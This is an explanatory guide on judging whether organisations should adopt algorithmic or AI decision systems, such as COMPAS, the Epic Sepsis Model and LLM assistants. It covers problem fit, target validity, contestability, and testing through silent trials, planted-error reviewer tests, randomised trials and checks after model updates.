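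Even if a score would help, it may not need machine learning. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a formula with two inputs did about as well as COMPAS, which had 137. The credit-scoring company FICO chose simpler models, which are easier to interpret, after finding that complex ones were only slightly better. When there are more qualified applicants than places, as with research grants, an organisation can draw lots among them instead of claiming to know who will do best. Wang and colleagues accept that a lottery may be unsuitable for setting bail, where equal treatment matters more.

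The organisation also needs evidence that the problem exists and that technology could help. At one agency that Kawakami and colleagues studied, leaders asked a team to build an algorithm to help with decisions about fraud investigations. The team tried to talk the leaders out of it, because the algorithm would have wrongly flagged many people for a very intrusive investigation.

An organisation should stop here if it cannot describe the problem without naming the product, or if a simpler change would work as well.

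### Would the use be acceptable if the system were never wrong?

If an organisation imagines that a system makes no errors, any remaining objections are to the use itself. The first check is whether that use is legal, and Robodebt would have failed it even if its arithmetic had been perfectly accurate.

Green wants policymakers to go further and set "red lines" that ban some uses however accurate the system is, including police facial recognition and predictive policing. He adds that more reliable human review could entrench such systems by making it harder to argue against using them at all.

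People disagree about which uses of AI are acceptable. Several US jurisdictions have banned police facial recognition, while Detroit kept it under tighter rules. An organisation therefore has to justify its own use, and how strong the case must be depends on the decision. Wang and colleagues expect a stronger justification from governments than from private firms, and when the consequences are severe or the person cannot go elsewhere. They also expect a stronger one when the decision imposes a burden, such as detention, than when it offers an opportunity. A travel agency that predicts who is about to book a holiday needs little justification, because a wrong prediction only means that someone sees an irrelevant advertisement.

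A perfectly accurate system can also cause problems outside the decision it was meant to improve. US transplant officials once considered using a score to give kidneys to the patients predicted to live longest after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get a transplant, so people with kidney disease would have had less reason to protect their remaining kidney function. Wang and colleagues say this was one reason the proposal was rejected.

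The organisation should stop if it has no legal basis for using the system, or if it would be unwilling to defend even a perfect version of it to the people affected.

### Does the decision follow rules or need judgement?

Some decisions require only applying a fixed rule to known facts, while others require someone to weigh conflicting aims in cases that nobody could have classified in advance. Green argues that the more a decision needs this kind of discretion, the less suitable it is for an algorithm.

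He combines this with the algorithm's trustworthiness, meaning its tested quality, not whether staff trust it. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness on the task it will be used for, and it predicts something the agency can measure reasonably well. Its code, training data and development are open to inspection. The higher the stakes, the stricter the tests should be. The table gives Green's recommendations, with examples added from other cases.

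| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit. *Example: Robodebt's income averaging* | People decide without the algorithm. *Example: COMPAS in the Loomis sentencing* |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm makes all or most of the decision. *Example: a well-tested program that calculates benefits from verified fortnightly pay* | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit. *Example: the child welfare score in Colorado* |

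Robodebt and the benefits program make the same kind of decision, in which the law sets the formula and an official has little to weigh. But Robodebt's software used the wrong income. With correct pay records, Robodebt would move to the bottom row, where Green warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse.

Sentencing is different because a judge has to balance punishment, public safety and the defendant's circumstances. COMPAS also used a secret method and had not been tested on Wisconsin's population. The Colorado social workers had to use judgement too, but a randomised trial showed that the score helped them. Green wants this sort of evidence of how people and an algorithm perform together, because people may use an accurate algorithm badly.

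Green describes the cells as the ends of two scales, since many decisions fall in between. An organisation can also divide a decision. For example, a benefits agency could let software calculate a claimant's income and have an official decide whether illness excuses a late application.

The table is a weaker guide when the algorithm is poor and the decision is rule-bound. Green's default is to leave the decision to people, but they may apply the rule even less accurately than the algorithm. The agency needs to know its own error rate before it can choose, and it may be able to repair the algorithm. But if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, the agency should not go ahead.

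### What can go wrong when a system predicts someone's future?

Green thinks machine learning may suit "pure prediction problems". The standard example is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The decision does not affect the weather, so a good forecast is all anyone needs. Wang and colleagues argue that few real decisions are like this, and say they have found none in which a prediction alone was enough to identify the best action.

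Wang and colleagues criticize what they call predictive optimization, in which machine learning predicts a future outcome for an individual and someone uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. The term excludes programs that apply benefit rules, which predict nothing, and software that sends police to particular areas, which makes no decision about an individual. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight of the most consequential, including COMPAS, the Allegheny screening tool, and products for hiring, lending and life insurance. The developers typically claimed that their systems were accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues raise seven objections to those claims.

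- **A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.** Software may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but tutoring will not help if the student is moving to another city. A decision can also change the outcome, as when high bail makes a defendant more likely to reoffend.
- **The target may not be what the decision-maker cares about.** Employers want good colleagues, but a hiring model may predict only how much someone will sell.
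- **The training data may come from different people.** A lender knows who repaid only among the applicants to whom it lent money.
- **Some outcomes are hard to predict with any method.** People commit some crimes on the spur of the moment. In one study, COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.
- **Errors may fall more heavily on one group,** and better engineering cannot always prevent this.
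- **A real chance to contest decisions is expensive,** which reduces the promised savings.
- **People adapt to the system.** COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree with statements such as "Some people must be treated roughly", and they can easily give the answer that will lower their score.

The objection about unequal errors rests on a mathematical result. Suppose that, in both groups, 60 per cent of people with a high-risk rating reoffend, and 20 per cent of those with a low-risk rating do. In group A, 500 of 1,000 people have a high rating, and in group B, 200 of 1,000 do. Of the 600 people in group A who do not reoffend, 200 (33 per cent) have a high rating. In group B, 80 of 720 (11 per cent) do. Someone who does not reoffend is therefore three times as likely to have a high rating in group A as in group B, even though the ratings mean the same thing in both. When the groups reoffend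 at different rates and prediction is imperfect, no score can make both the meaning of the ratings and these error rates equal across groups, so someone has to choose between them.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate". Developers and the organisations that use their systems should have to answer the objections before deployment, rather than critics having to prove harm afterwards. Wang and colleagues offer 27 questions for this purpose. In the abstract of the published version, they state the thesis less strongly, writing that the concerns cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms" (Wang and colleagues, 2024).

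The objections probably apply well beyond the eight cases, because they follow from the way developers build these systems. But the evidence is uneven, and for the life insurance product it was only partial or circumstantial on all seven points. A system that falls short of its developer's claims may also still be no worse than the old way of deciding. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and allow that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harm.

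The score helped in Colorado, so banning all such predictions would go too far. The Colorado trial is also the sort of evidence that Wang and colleagues want deployers to produce, although people used the score only as advice. It seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on the deployer when decisions impose serious burdens, and an organisation that cannot answer the objections should stop.

### Does the target measure what the organisation cares about?

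A system is valid if it predicts what the organisation thinks it predicts. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) treats validity as a condition for judging anything else about a system, since it is hard to tell whether the system is fair without knowing what its scores mean.

They use arrests as an example. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but nobody can observe all crime, so developers train their models on who was arrested again. Suppose that in each of two districts, 300 of 1,000 released defendants reoffend. The police arrest 180 of the 300 in the district they patrol heavily and 90 of the 300 in the other. A model that predicted these arrests perfectly would show no errors when tested against arrest records, but it would rate defendants in the heavily patrolled district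 as twice as risky on average, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

The health algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness had the same kind of fault. In both cases, more data of the same kind would only make the system better at predicting the wrong thing.

Coston and colleagues suggest exposing such gaps by imagining an oracle who can answer any question about the future. A child welfare agency might ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year, then compare that question with the outcomes in its records. One possible proxy is whether someone reports the family again. But people may report a family where there is no harm, or fail to report one where there is, and they are more likely to report poor families and families of colour whatever the true risk. Another is whether the agency removes the child from home, but the agency only learns this about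 families it investigates.

Coston and colleagues adapt several further checks from the social sciences. Experts can judge whether the target covers the right things. The organisation can compare the target with a better measure, if one exists, and check that it does not measure something related instead, such as poverty rather than neglect. It can also check whether the scores predict other signs of the same problem. In Allegheny County, children with high scores for risk of removal from home were more likely to go to hospital with an injury. This supports the target, although hospital records would miss neglect that causes no injury.

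Past decisions can distort a target too. Wang and colleagues describe a model that rated asthma patients as less likely to return to hospital. Their risk looked low because doctors had often sent them to intensive care, where they received better treatment. A hospital that relied on the model to decide who needed extra care might have withdrawn the treatment that kept these patients well. Statistical methods can correct for this if the records include all the factors that influenced both the decision and the outcome, but records often leave out some of these factors.

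No target matches perfectly, so Coston and colleagues ask how large the mismatch is. An organisation should stop if it knows that scores will be systematically wrong for a group and it cannot change the target or correct for the difference.

### Do the data and past tests match these people and this workplace?

A system with a valid target can still be unsuitable if the developer tested it on different people. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool that US courts use before trial, drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. Yet Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in that data. A score that indicated a 20 per cent risk in the original data might indicate about 2 per cent there, so courts that use the same cut-off will detain too many people.

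Even an organisation's own records may leave out some of the people its decisions affect. Coston and colleagues cite research on consumer lending that found much smaller differences between groups among approved applicants than among all applicants. A lender that tests a model only on its existing borrowers could therefore miss a problem that affects the people it turns away.

The best-known example of a poor match is the Epic Sepsis Model, which is meant to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic Systems, which makes software for managing patient records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to Wang and colleagues, the company claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen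 patient who does not. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, which they called "substantially worse" than the developer had reported (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Doctors could dismiss the false alarms, but they had no alarm to review for the patients it missed.

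Epic disputed the findings. Part of the disagreement was about what the model should predict, because Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that this definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alarm that depends on the order may come too late to help.

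Later tests gave very different results from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists AUCs for the original model ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. The company's figure and the Michigan one could therefore each be right for some hospitals, but a hospital had to check to know which applied to it.

In 2022, Epic released a new version that hospitals can adjust using their own past data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had made this adjustment. The new version outperformed the original at all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92.

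The setting still mattered a great deal. To catch 60 per cent of the sepsis cases in the study, one health system had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those thresholds, only 13 to 26 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30 per cent of sepsis cases had already met the criteria by then, so the study left them out. If they are included, the model caught about 42 per cent of Michigan's cases rather than 60. A hospital that is slow to run blood counts might do worse. The study did not test whether the model saved lives.

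By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the new model locally.

A system can also be a poor match for the workplace for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Frontline staff told Kawakami and colleagues about tools that conflicted with the policies they had to follow. An organisation should not go ahead if it knows of a mismatch like this that it cannot remove. If nobody has tested the system on people similar to those it would affect, the organisation should do so in a local trial before using it for real decisions.

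### Can people learn of a decision and contest it?

A person can contest a decision only if they know about it, can see the data and reasons behind it, and can appeal to someone who can change it. Wang and colleagues found that none of the eight systems they examined seemed to meet this standard. For example, errors in criminal records have led to wrong COMPAS scores, but defendants cannot correct the information the program uses.

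With the help of a predictive algorithm, Dutch authorities wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of welfare fraud. Wang and colleagues report that many decisions were based on incorrect data and that the parents had no recourse. Some ended up with debts of hundreds of thousands of euros, and the scandal led the government to resign.

An organisation should count the work of handling appeals when it estimates what a system will save. Suppose software saves 15 minutes on each of 10,000 claims, or 2,500 hours in total. If one claimant in ten appeals and each appeal takes two and a half hours, appeals will take up all the time saved. An organisation that makes appeals difficult may look efficient only because the people affected are left with the consequences of its errors.

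A welfare agency may have a legitimate reason not to publish exactly what triggers a fraud check, but it can still tell a claimant what evidence led to a refusal and let the claimant answer it. If an organisation can't explain a serious decision to the person affected, or lacks the resources to hear an appeal, it should not use the system for that decision.

### Who should answer these questions?

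Developers cannot answer all these questions alone. Staff may know that a record means something different from its label, and the people affected may disagree with the agency about what the problem is. Kawakami and colleagues spent eight months designing the Situate AI Guidebook with 32 people from four US public agencies and three community advocacy groups. The participants included agency leaders, AI developers, frontline workers and community advocates.

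The guidebook contains 132 questions: 52 on goals and intended use, 38 on social and legal matters, 18 on data and modelling, and 24 on how the agency will run the system. One question asks staff to imagine the ideal team to monitor the tool, compare it with the team they will actually have, and consider what risks the difference creates.

A facilitator chooses the topics and invites the relevant people to a workshop. They don't have to discuss every question. For example, the guidebook recommends 19 of the 52 questions on goals. The facilitator then writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, the main arguments against it and any work still to do. Finally, the agency publishes the report and invites comments.

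One frontline worker wanted attendance at the workshops to be compulsory, because busy staff would otherwise skip them and those who came might not be typical. The worker also suggested that social workers first meet separately and write down their concerns, since many would find it daunting to object in front of managers.

Kawakami and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions so that staff would not treat the guidebook as a form to complete. They also dropped a requirement that everyone agree, which participants considered impractical. These choices make honest discussion more likely, but they also let an agency record a serious objection and carry on. It would be safer to decide before the workshop which answers will end the project.

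The guidebook is also designed for discussions among an agency's own workers, and the public takes part mainly after the report is written. Data & Society (2026) recommends involving communities before deployment. It suggests starting an impact assessment when an agency first asks suppliers for information, so that the agency can check products against residents' concerns before choosing one.

The agencies in the study planned to pilot the guidebook, and Kawakami and colleagues describe Version 1 as a work in progress. The study shows what staff and advocates wanted to discuss, but not whether agencies that use the guidebook reject more bad systems.

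### What changes with general-purpose models?

The provider of a sepsis model has chosen what it predicts and can say which patients it was tested on, but the provider of a general-purpose language model has usually not chosen a task or tested the model for the office that wants to use it. A housing office could use the same model to check whether an application is complete, summarise a medical letter or rank applicants by need. Ranking applicants requires far more judgement than checking for missing documents, so the office should approve or reject each use separately.

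The office also has to define the target in its instructions to the model, a choice that a developer would otherwise have made. If an officer asks for a ranking by "vulnerability" without defining it, the model may weigh factors that the housing rules exclude, and a colleague who words the request differently may get a different ranking. The oracle question is still useful here. If the office wants to know who will become homeless within three months without help, it can at least check whether the files contain the information needed to judge that.

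An employer that asks a language model whether an applicant will stay for two years is predicting an individual's future, so most of Wang and colleagues' objections apply. The employer may also have less evidence of accuracy than the buyer of a specialised hiring product, because the model's answers may never have been compared with how long similar employees stayed.

Good results on general tests don't show that a model will work for a particular task. A model may write excellent summaries of medical research and still misread the handwritten letters that a housing office receives. The office therefore needs to meet Green's condition that an algorithm be "rigorously evaluated for the task at hand", and to repeat the evaluation if the provider replaces the model or staff start using it for something else.

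New uses can appear without anyone deciding to introduce them. An officer allowed to summarise files with the tool can add "and recommend a decision" to the same request. The office can reduce this risk by limiting which files the tool can open, using fixed instructions for common tasks and checking a sample of requests. If the office cannot keep the model out of decisions it has not assessed, it should not connect the model to people's case files.

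## How can the system and its reviewers be tested before launch?

A system can seem suited to a decision on paper and still fail on live cases, or work well until staff begin to rely on it. Green therefore wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that their staff can oversee it and that it will improve decisions. He recommends laboratory experiments with lay people, which are quick and low-risk, followed by experiments with the staff who would use the algorithm. An agency with little time could test only its own staff, since lay people and professionals sometimes respond differently to the same AI.

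Hospitals have done much of the work on such tests. The table lists four, starting with those least risky for the people affected.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Past local cases | Accuracy on the organisation's own records, overall and by group | Whether live data will look the same, or how staff will respond |
| Silent trial | Accuracy on live cases, missing data, number of alerts | Whether reviewers catch errors, or whether outcomes improve |
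| Planted-error test | Reviewers' catch rate and false override rate | How often the system is really wrong |
| Limited live trial | Whether decisions and outcomes improve in ordinary work | Rare harms |

### Past cases and the silent trial

The cheapest test is to run the system on cases the organisation has already decided, after people who cannot see its output have established the right answers. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that searches cancer patients' notes for side effects of immunotherapy. On 263 past notes, it scored 0.92 out of 1 for current side effects, on a measure that combines the share of side effects it found with the share of its findings that were right. The team also tried a plain search for 779 keywords, which detected side effects about as well as some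 of the AI systems they compared. The keyword search could not grade severity, which the team needed, but an organisation that only wanted to find the relevant notes might not have needed AI.

The team then ran a silent trial, in which the system processed 884 new notes over three months without influencing anyone's care. Its scores on comparable yes-or-no questions fell to between 0.72 and 0.79. The researchers think the scores fell because the patients, the note templates and the doctors' wording had changed since the older notes were written.

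*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a much worse failure at a children's hospital in Toronto. An AI model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on past images but fell to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The model classed every kidney as obstructed. The new patients were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, but adjusting for these differences barely helped. The main cause was that the team had trained the model on JPEG files, and the new images were PNG files. Converting them raised the AUC to 0.85, and after retraining, the model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

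A doctor using the model would soon have noticed that it flagged everyone, but could have taken much longer to notice a subtler fault in the data. *DEPLOYR*, a paper on running hospital models on live records, adds that past cases can also mislead because developers sometimes select them using information that arrives only later. For example, a benefits agency might test its software on completed claims and leave out those that people later withdrew, but on the day a claim comes in, no one can tell whether it will be withdrawn.

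A silent trial has to run long enough to include ordinary variation. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a silent trial of a model that predicts how long children will stay in hospital. The trial lasted six months and covered 1,052 admissions, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. However, there is no agreed standard for silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a review that found hospitals conduct them in hugely different ways, with some measuring things of no clinical use. The researchers want silent trials to be mandatory for medical AI.

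### Planting errors in the reviewers' work

A silent trial cannot test the reviewers, because nobody sees the system's output. To test them, the organisation can give the people who will do the job a set of cases with known answers, in which some of the system's outputs are wrong. The reviewers should have their usual screens, time limits and interruptions, and should not know which outputs are wrong.

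Gallifant and colleagues' next experiment shows why the errors need to be known in advance. Seventeen research staff reviewed 20 notes, some with the AI system's suggestions and some without. With the suggestions, they took a median of about four minutes per note instead of seven, and graded all six possible side effects correctly in 26 per cent of notes instead of 19 per cent. They also agreed with each other far more often, but the researchers could not tell how much of this agreement came from better judgement and how much from accepting the same suggestions without enough scrutiny. A test with planted errors could separate the two.

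Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for testing whether they catch errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw an AI coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of what might have gone wrong.

Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Airports face this problem when they add fictional weapons to X-ray images of luggage. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged 34 per cent to be unrealistic in some way. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object. Screeners also described guns lying on top of a small purse, which is an unrealistic place to hide one. Screeners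 at the airport detected 88 per cent of the inserted weapons, but they might do worse with real ones. EU rules require a screener who falls below a minimum detection rate to retrain and pass a test before returning to work, so unrealistic images could also let a weak screener keep working.

An organisation can make its test more realistic by reusing errors the system made on past cases and in the silent trial. Even these will probably be easier to catch than the average error, because someone has already found them. The organisation should also include errors that follow from a suspected flaw, such as wrong decisions about people with irregular earnings, and report the catch rate for them separately.

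Finding an error does not always keep it out of the final decision. Hopkins's *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back* describes a Florida lawyer who said he had removed invented cases from an AI-written draft, but the uncorrected draft reached the court. A test should therefore count a planted error as caught only if the decision that would take effect is right.

### How many errors are enough?

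If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 50 to 69 per cent. This range is a 95 per cent confidence interval, which means that the method used to calculate it captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests. The range narrows slowly as more errors are planted.

| Planted errors | Caught | Plausible catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 41–77% |
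| 100 | 60 | 50–69% |
| 400 | 240 | 55–65% |

Even reviewers who catch all 60 planted errors could have a miss rate of nearly 5 per cent, because at a 5 per cent miss rate they would still catch all 60 in about one test in 20 (0.95^60 is roughly 0.05). As a rule of thumb, if reviewers catch all n planted errors, the upper limit on their miss rate is 3 ÷ n. To show a miss rate below 1 per cent, an organisation therefore has to plant about 300 errors, and the reviewers must catch every one.

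The same arithmetic applies to small groups of patients. When Kwong and colleagues checked their corrected model by sex, it caught every obstructed kidney among girls, but girls accounted for only six of the 75 records of obstructed kidneys. A model that missed more than a third of such cases could still get all six right by chance.

These ranges assume that each result is independent. If five officers each see 20 planted errors, one careless officer can affect 20 results. Researchers allow for this by enlarging the sample, often by half or more. If the sample stays at 100 errors, the same allowance widens the plausible range for the catch rate to between 48 and 71 per cent.

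The number of correct outputs in the test matters too. Suppose a benefits agency expects its software to get 5 per cent of claims wrong. At that rate, a test with 100 errors needs 2,000 claims, which take 333 hours to review at ten minutes each. The agency could put the same 100 errors into 500 claims and finish in 83 hours, but people find errors more easily when they are common, so the test would probably overstate the catch rate. The longer test also gives a precise false override rate. If officers wrongly change 95 of the 1,900 correct outputs, the true rate is probably between 4 and 6 per cent. If they also catch 60 per cent of the errors, their review would raise the error rate from 5 to about 7 per cent.

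### People alone, the system alone, or both?

Even if its reviewers are good, an organisation still has to test whether it needs the system by comparing people working alone, the system working alone, and people working with the system. Vaccaro recommends randomised experiments for this comparison, according to MIT Sloan. The organisation should also test whatever it would do without the system, such as hiring more staff or adopting a simple checklist.

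The total number of errors may not settle the matter. In this invented example, each arrangement handles 1,000 similar benefit claims.

| | Wrong refusals | Wrong approvals | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Software alone | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Officers with software | 55 | 35 | 90 |

Officers with software make the fewest errors, but they wrongly refuse 15 more people than officers alone. If a wrong refusal does more than three times as much harm as a wrong approval, the agency should have officers decide without the software. It should also make the same table for each main group of claimants, because results can improve overall while getting worse for one group.

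*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that made this comparison in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decides whether arrested people must deposit money (cash bail) or can go home on a promise to return. The Public Safety Assessment uses a fixed formula, based on age and criminal history, to score the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge saw in a randomly chosen half of the 1,891 cases.

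Seeing the formula's recommendation made the judge agree with it more often, in 75.5 per cent of cases rather than 69.9, but did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The judge imposed cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, while the formula recommended it in 36 per cent. If the court had followed the formula automatically, it would have imposed more needless bail, especially on non-white people. When the researchers gave the same information to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions.

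The best choice again depended on how bad each kind of error was considered to be. For new violent crime, the judge alone was preferable to the formula if needless bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as wrongly releasing someone. For missed court dates, needless bail had to be at least 1.63 times as bad. At lower values, it was unclear from the data which was better. These are interim results from about 40 per cent of the trial's cases. They are consistent with the wider evidence reviewed in *Man and Machine*, where Dyevre (2026) finds that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

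### When nobody learns the right answer

Ben-Michael and colleagues had to deal with missing outcomes. If a judge sets bail, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court without it. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they reject, and employers with people they do not hire.

Leaving the cases that staff rejected out of a test can make a system look much better than it is. Suppose 200 people with irregular earnings apply for a loan. Staff approve only the 50 who bring strong references, and 45 of them repay. A system without data on the references learns that 90 per cent of such borrowers repay, so it approves all 200. If only 60 per cent of the other 150 would repay, the repayment rate for the whole group would be 67.5 per cent. A test on the lender's past loans would not reveal this, because all the borrowers in it had references.

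Random assignment solves part of the problem. Suppose defendants are randomly split into two groups of 1,000, and the judge sees the score for only one group. The judge releases 750 people without bail in each group. Of those released, 600 return to court in the group without the score and 620 in the group with it, so the score reduces wrong releases from 150 to 130. Nobody knows how many of the 250 people given bail in each group would have returned without it. But because the groups were formed at random, the total number of people who would return if released without bail should be about the same in both. The group with the score has 20 more of these people among those released, so it should have about 20 fewer among those given bail. The score therefore prevents about 40 errors: 20 wrong releases and 20 needless bail decisions.

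This method cannot measure exactly how well the system would perform alone, because the formula alone did not decide any defendant's case in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead calculated the best and worst results the formula could have had. An organisation can do something similar by assuming first that every rejected applicant whom the system would approve turns out well, and then that none does. If the system looks better only under the first assumption, the test has not shown that it is better. A lender could also approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally reject and see who repays. A court or child protection agency usually cannot take such risks with people's safety.

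### A limited live trial

In a live trial, staff use the system for real decisions, but only in some offices or for some cases, and the organisation compares the results with similar cases handled in the usual way. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a live trial of 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and treat patients, to work with or without an assistant based on the language model GPT-4o. The assistant read the officers' notes and warned them of possible mistakes.

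Expert reviewers found that officers with the assistant recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. If the researchers had measured only the quality of the notes, the trial would have looked like a clear success. But treatment failed for about 2 per cent of patients in both groups. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the assistant's effect was between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

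The officers' responses to warnings may be part of the explanation. Experts examined 1,000 cases with the most serious kind of warning and rated 92 per cent of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. But the officers followed it fully in only a fifth of cases, and the experts considered the officers' decision to follow or disregard it unjustified in 72 per cent. Testing the assistant's accuracy would not have revealed how the officers responded to its advice.

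Such studies also have to be large. The trial needed about 9,000 patients to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2 to 1 per cent, and would have needed more than 100,000 to detect modest changes in deaths or hospital admissions. An organisation that tries a system on a few hundred people and sees no serious harm has learned very little about rare harms.

An organisation can still limit the damage by starting with decisions that staff can reverse and keeping the old process ready. In a Kenyan trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. Such limits matter even more for AI agents. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, and most deployers lack the resources to test its behaviour thoroughly. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology*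 recommends that agents first go live with limited privileges, explicit human approval and a tested fallback.

### Why set the pass mark first?

An organisation that has spent a year on a system will be tempted to look for a test that the system passes. If the organisation checks 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of showing an improvement by luck, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look like a success.

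A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening shows how to avoid this. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report results for 105,915 women. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the comparison group. In the other group, AI was used to choose whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and to help them find cancers. The main measure was the number of cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next screening. Under the protocol, AI-supported screening would pass if the trial could rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more in these cancers.

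Screening with AI led to 12 per cent fewer such cancers, with a plausible range from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, so it passed. It would have failed on the same data with a limit of 15 per cent, which is why the limit had to be set before the results were known. The researchers also reported results by severity, and screening with AI missed 38 of the larger or more advanced tumours, compared with 48 without it. It detected a larger share of cancers overall and across age groups and breast densities.

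The Kenyan trial had no such limit for harm. Agweyu and colleagues found no safety problem linked to the assistant, but warn that this does not prove care is as safe with it as without it.

For human review, the organisation should set a minimum catch rate, a maximum false override rate and a maximum error rate for each main group, and compare each limit with the unfavourable end of the plausible range around the test result. If it needs reviewers to catch at least 60 per cent of errors, they would have to catch about 70 out of 100 in the test, because their true catch rate could be lower than their test result.

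### When the provider changes the model

Test results apply only to the version tested. The Kenyan trial used GPT-4o as it was in May 2025, and much stronger models were available by the time the results appeared. A newer model may well give better advice, but it may also make different mistakes that the officers have not learned to recognise.

Even a small change to a system can affect its performance when the model stays the same. Gallifant and colleagues' system ran some steps three times and used another AI to resolve the differences. Without this procedure, its score for detecting current side effects dropped from 0.92 to 0.78. The paper on pathology recommends considering new tests after changes to the model, instructions, data sources, permissions or user interface.

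Two systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To make both equally reliable, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's.

After each update, the organisation can run the new version on a reserved set of past cases that the provider has never seen and closely check every answer that changed, instead of repeating all the tests. If the changes are few and harmless, a short silent run may be enough. If the new version makes new kinds of error, the reviewers need another planted-error test. In the meantime, the organisation should be able to return to the old version, as *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends for medical AI.

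### What can a small buyer do?

A small council that buys finished software cannot run a trial with thousands of people. If it makes 300 decisions a year and the software gets 5 per cent wrong, it will have only 15 errors to study. If reviewers caught nine of them, their true catch rate could be anywhere from 36 to 80 per cent.

A small test can still expose very inaccurate software. If software gets one case in five wrong, a check of 20 past cases has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one error. If it gets one case in 50 wrong, the chance is only 33 per cent. The council should ask the provider for large tests of general accuracy, and use its own cases to look for local problems such as missing data or unusual claimants. It can also pool its results with other councils that use the same version of the software.

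Organisations can also run silent trials of finished products. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes one in the UK's National Health Service, in which radiologists could not see the AI's output. Because the trial did not change patients' care, managers could approve it as an evaluation of the service. The team used the results to configure the product and prepare its safety documents.

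Before signing a contract, the council can ask the provider:

- which version it tested, on whom, and how it established the right answers;
- how often each kind of error occurred in each main group;
- how many errors reviewers caught when they used the product at a normal pace;
- whether the council can run the product silently and export its outputs;
- how much notice it will get of an update, and whether it can delay or reverse one.

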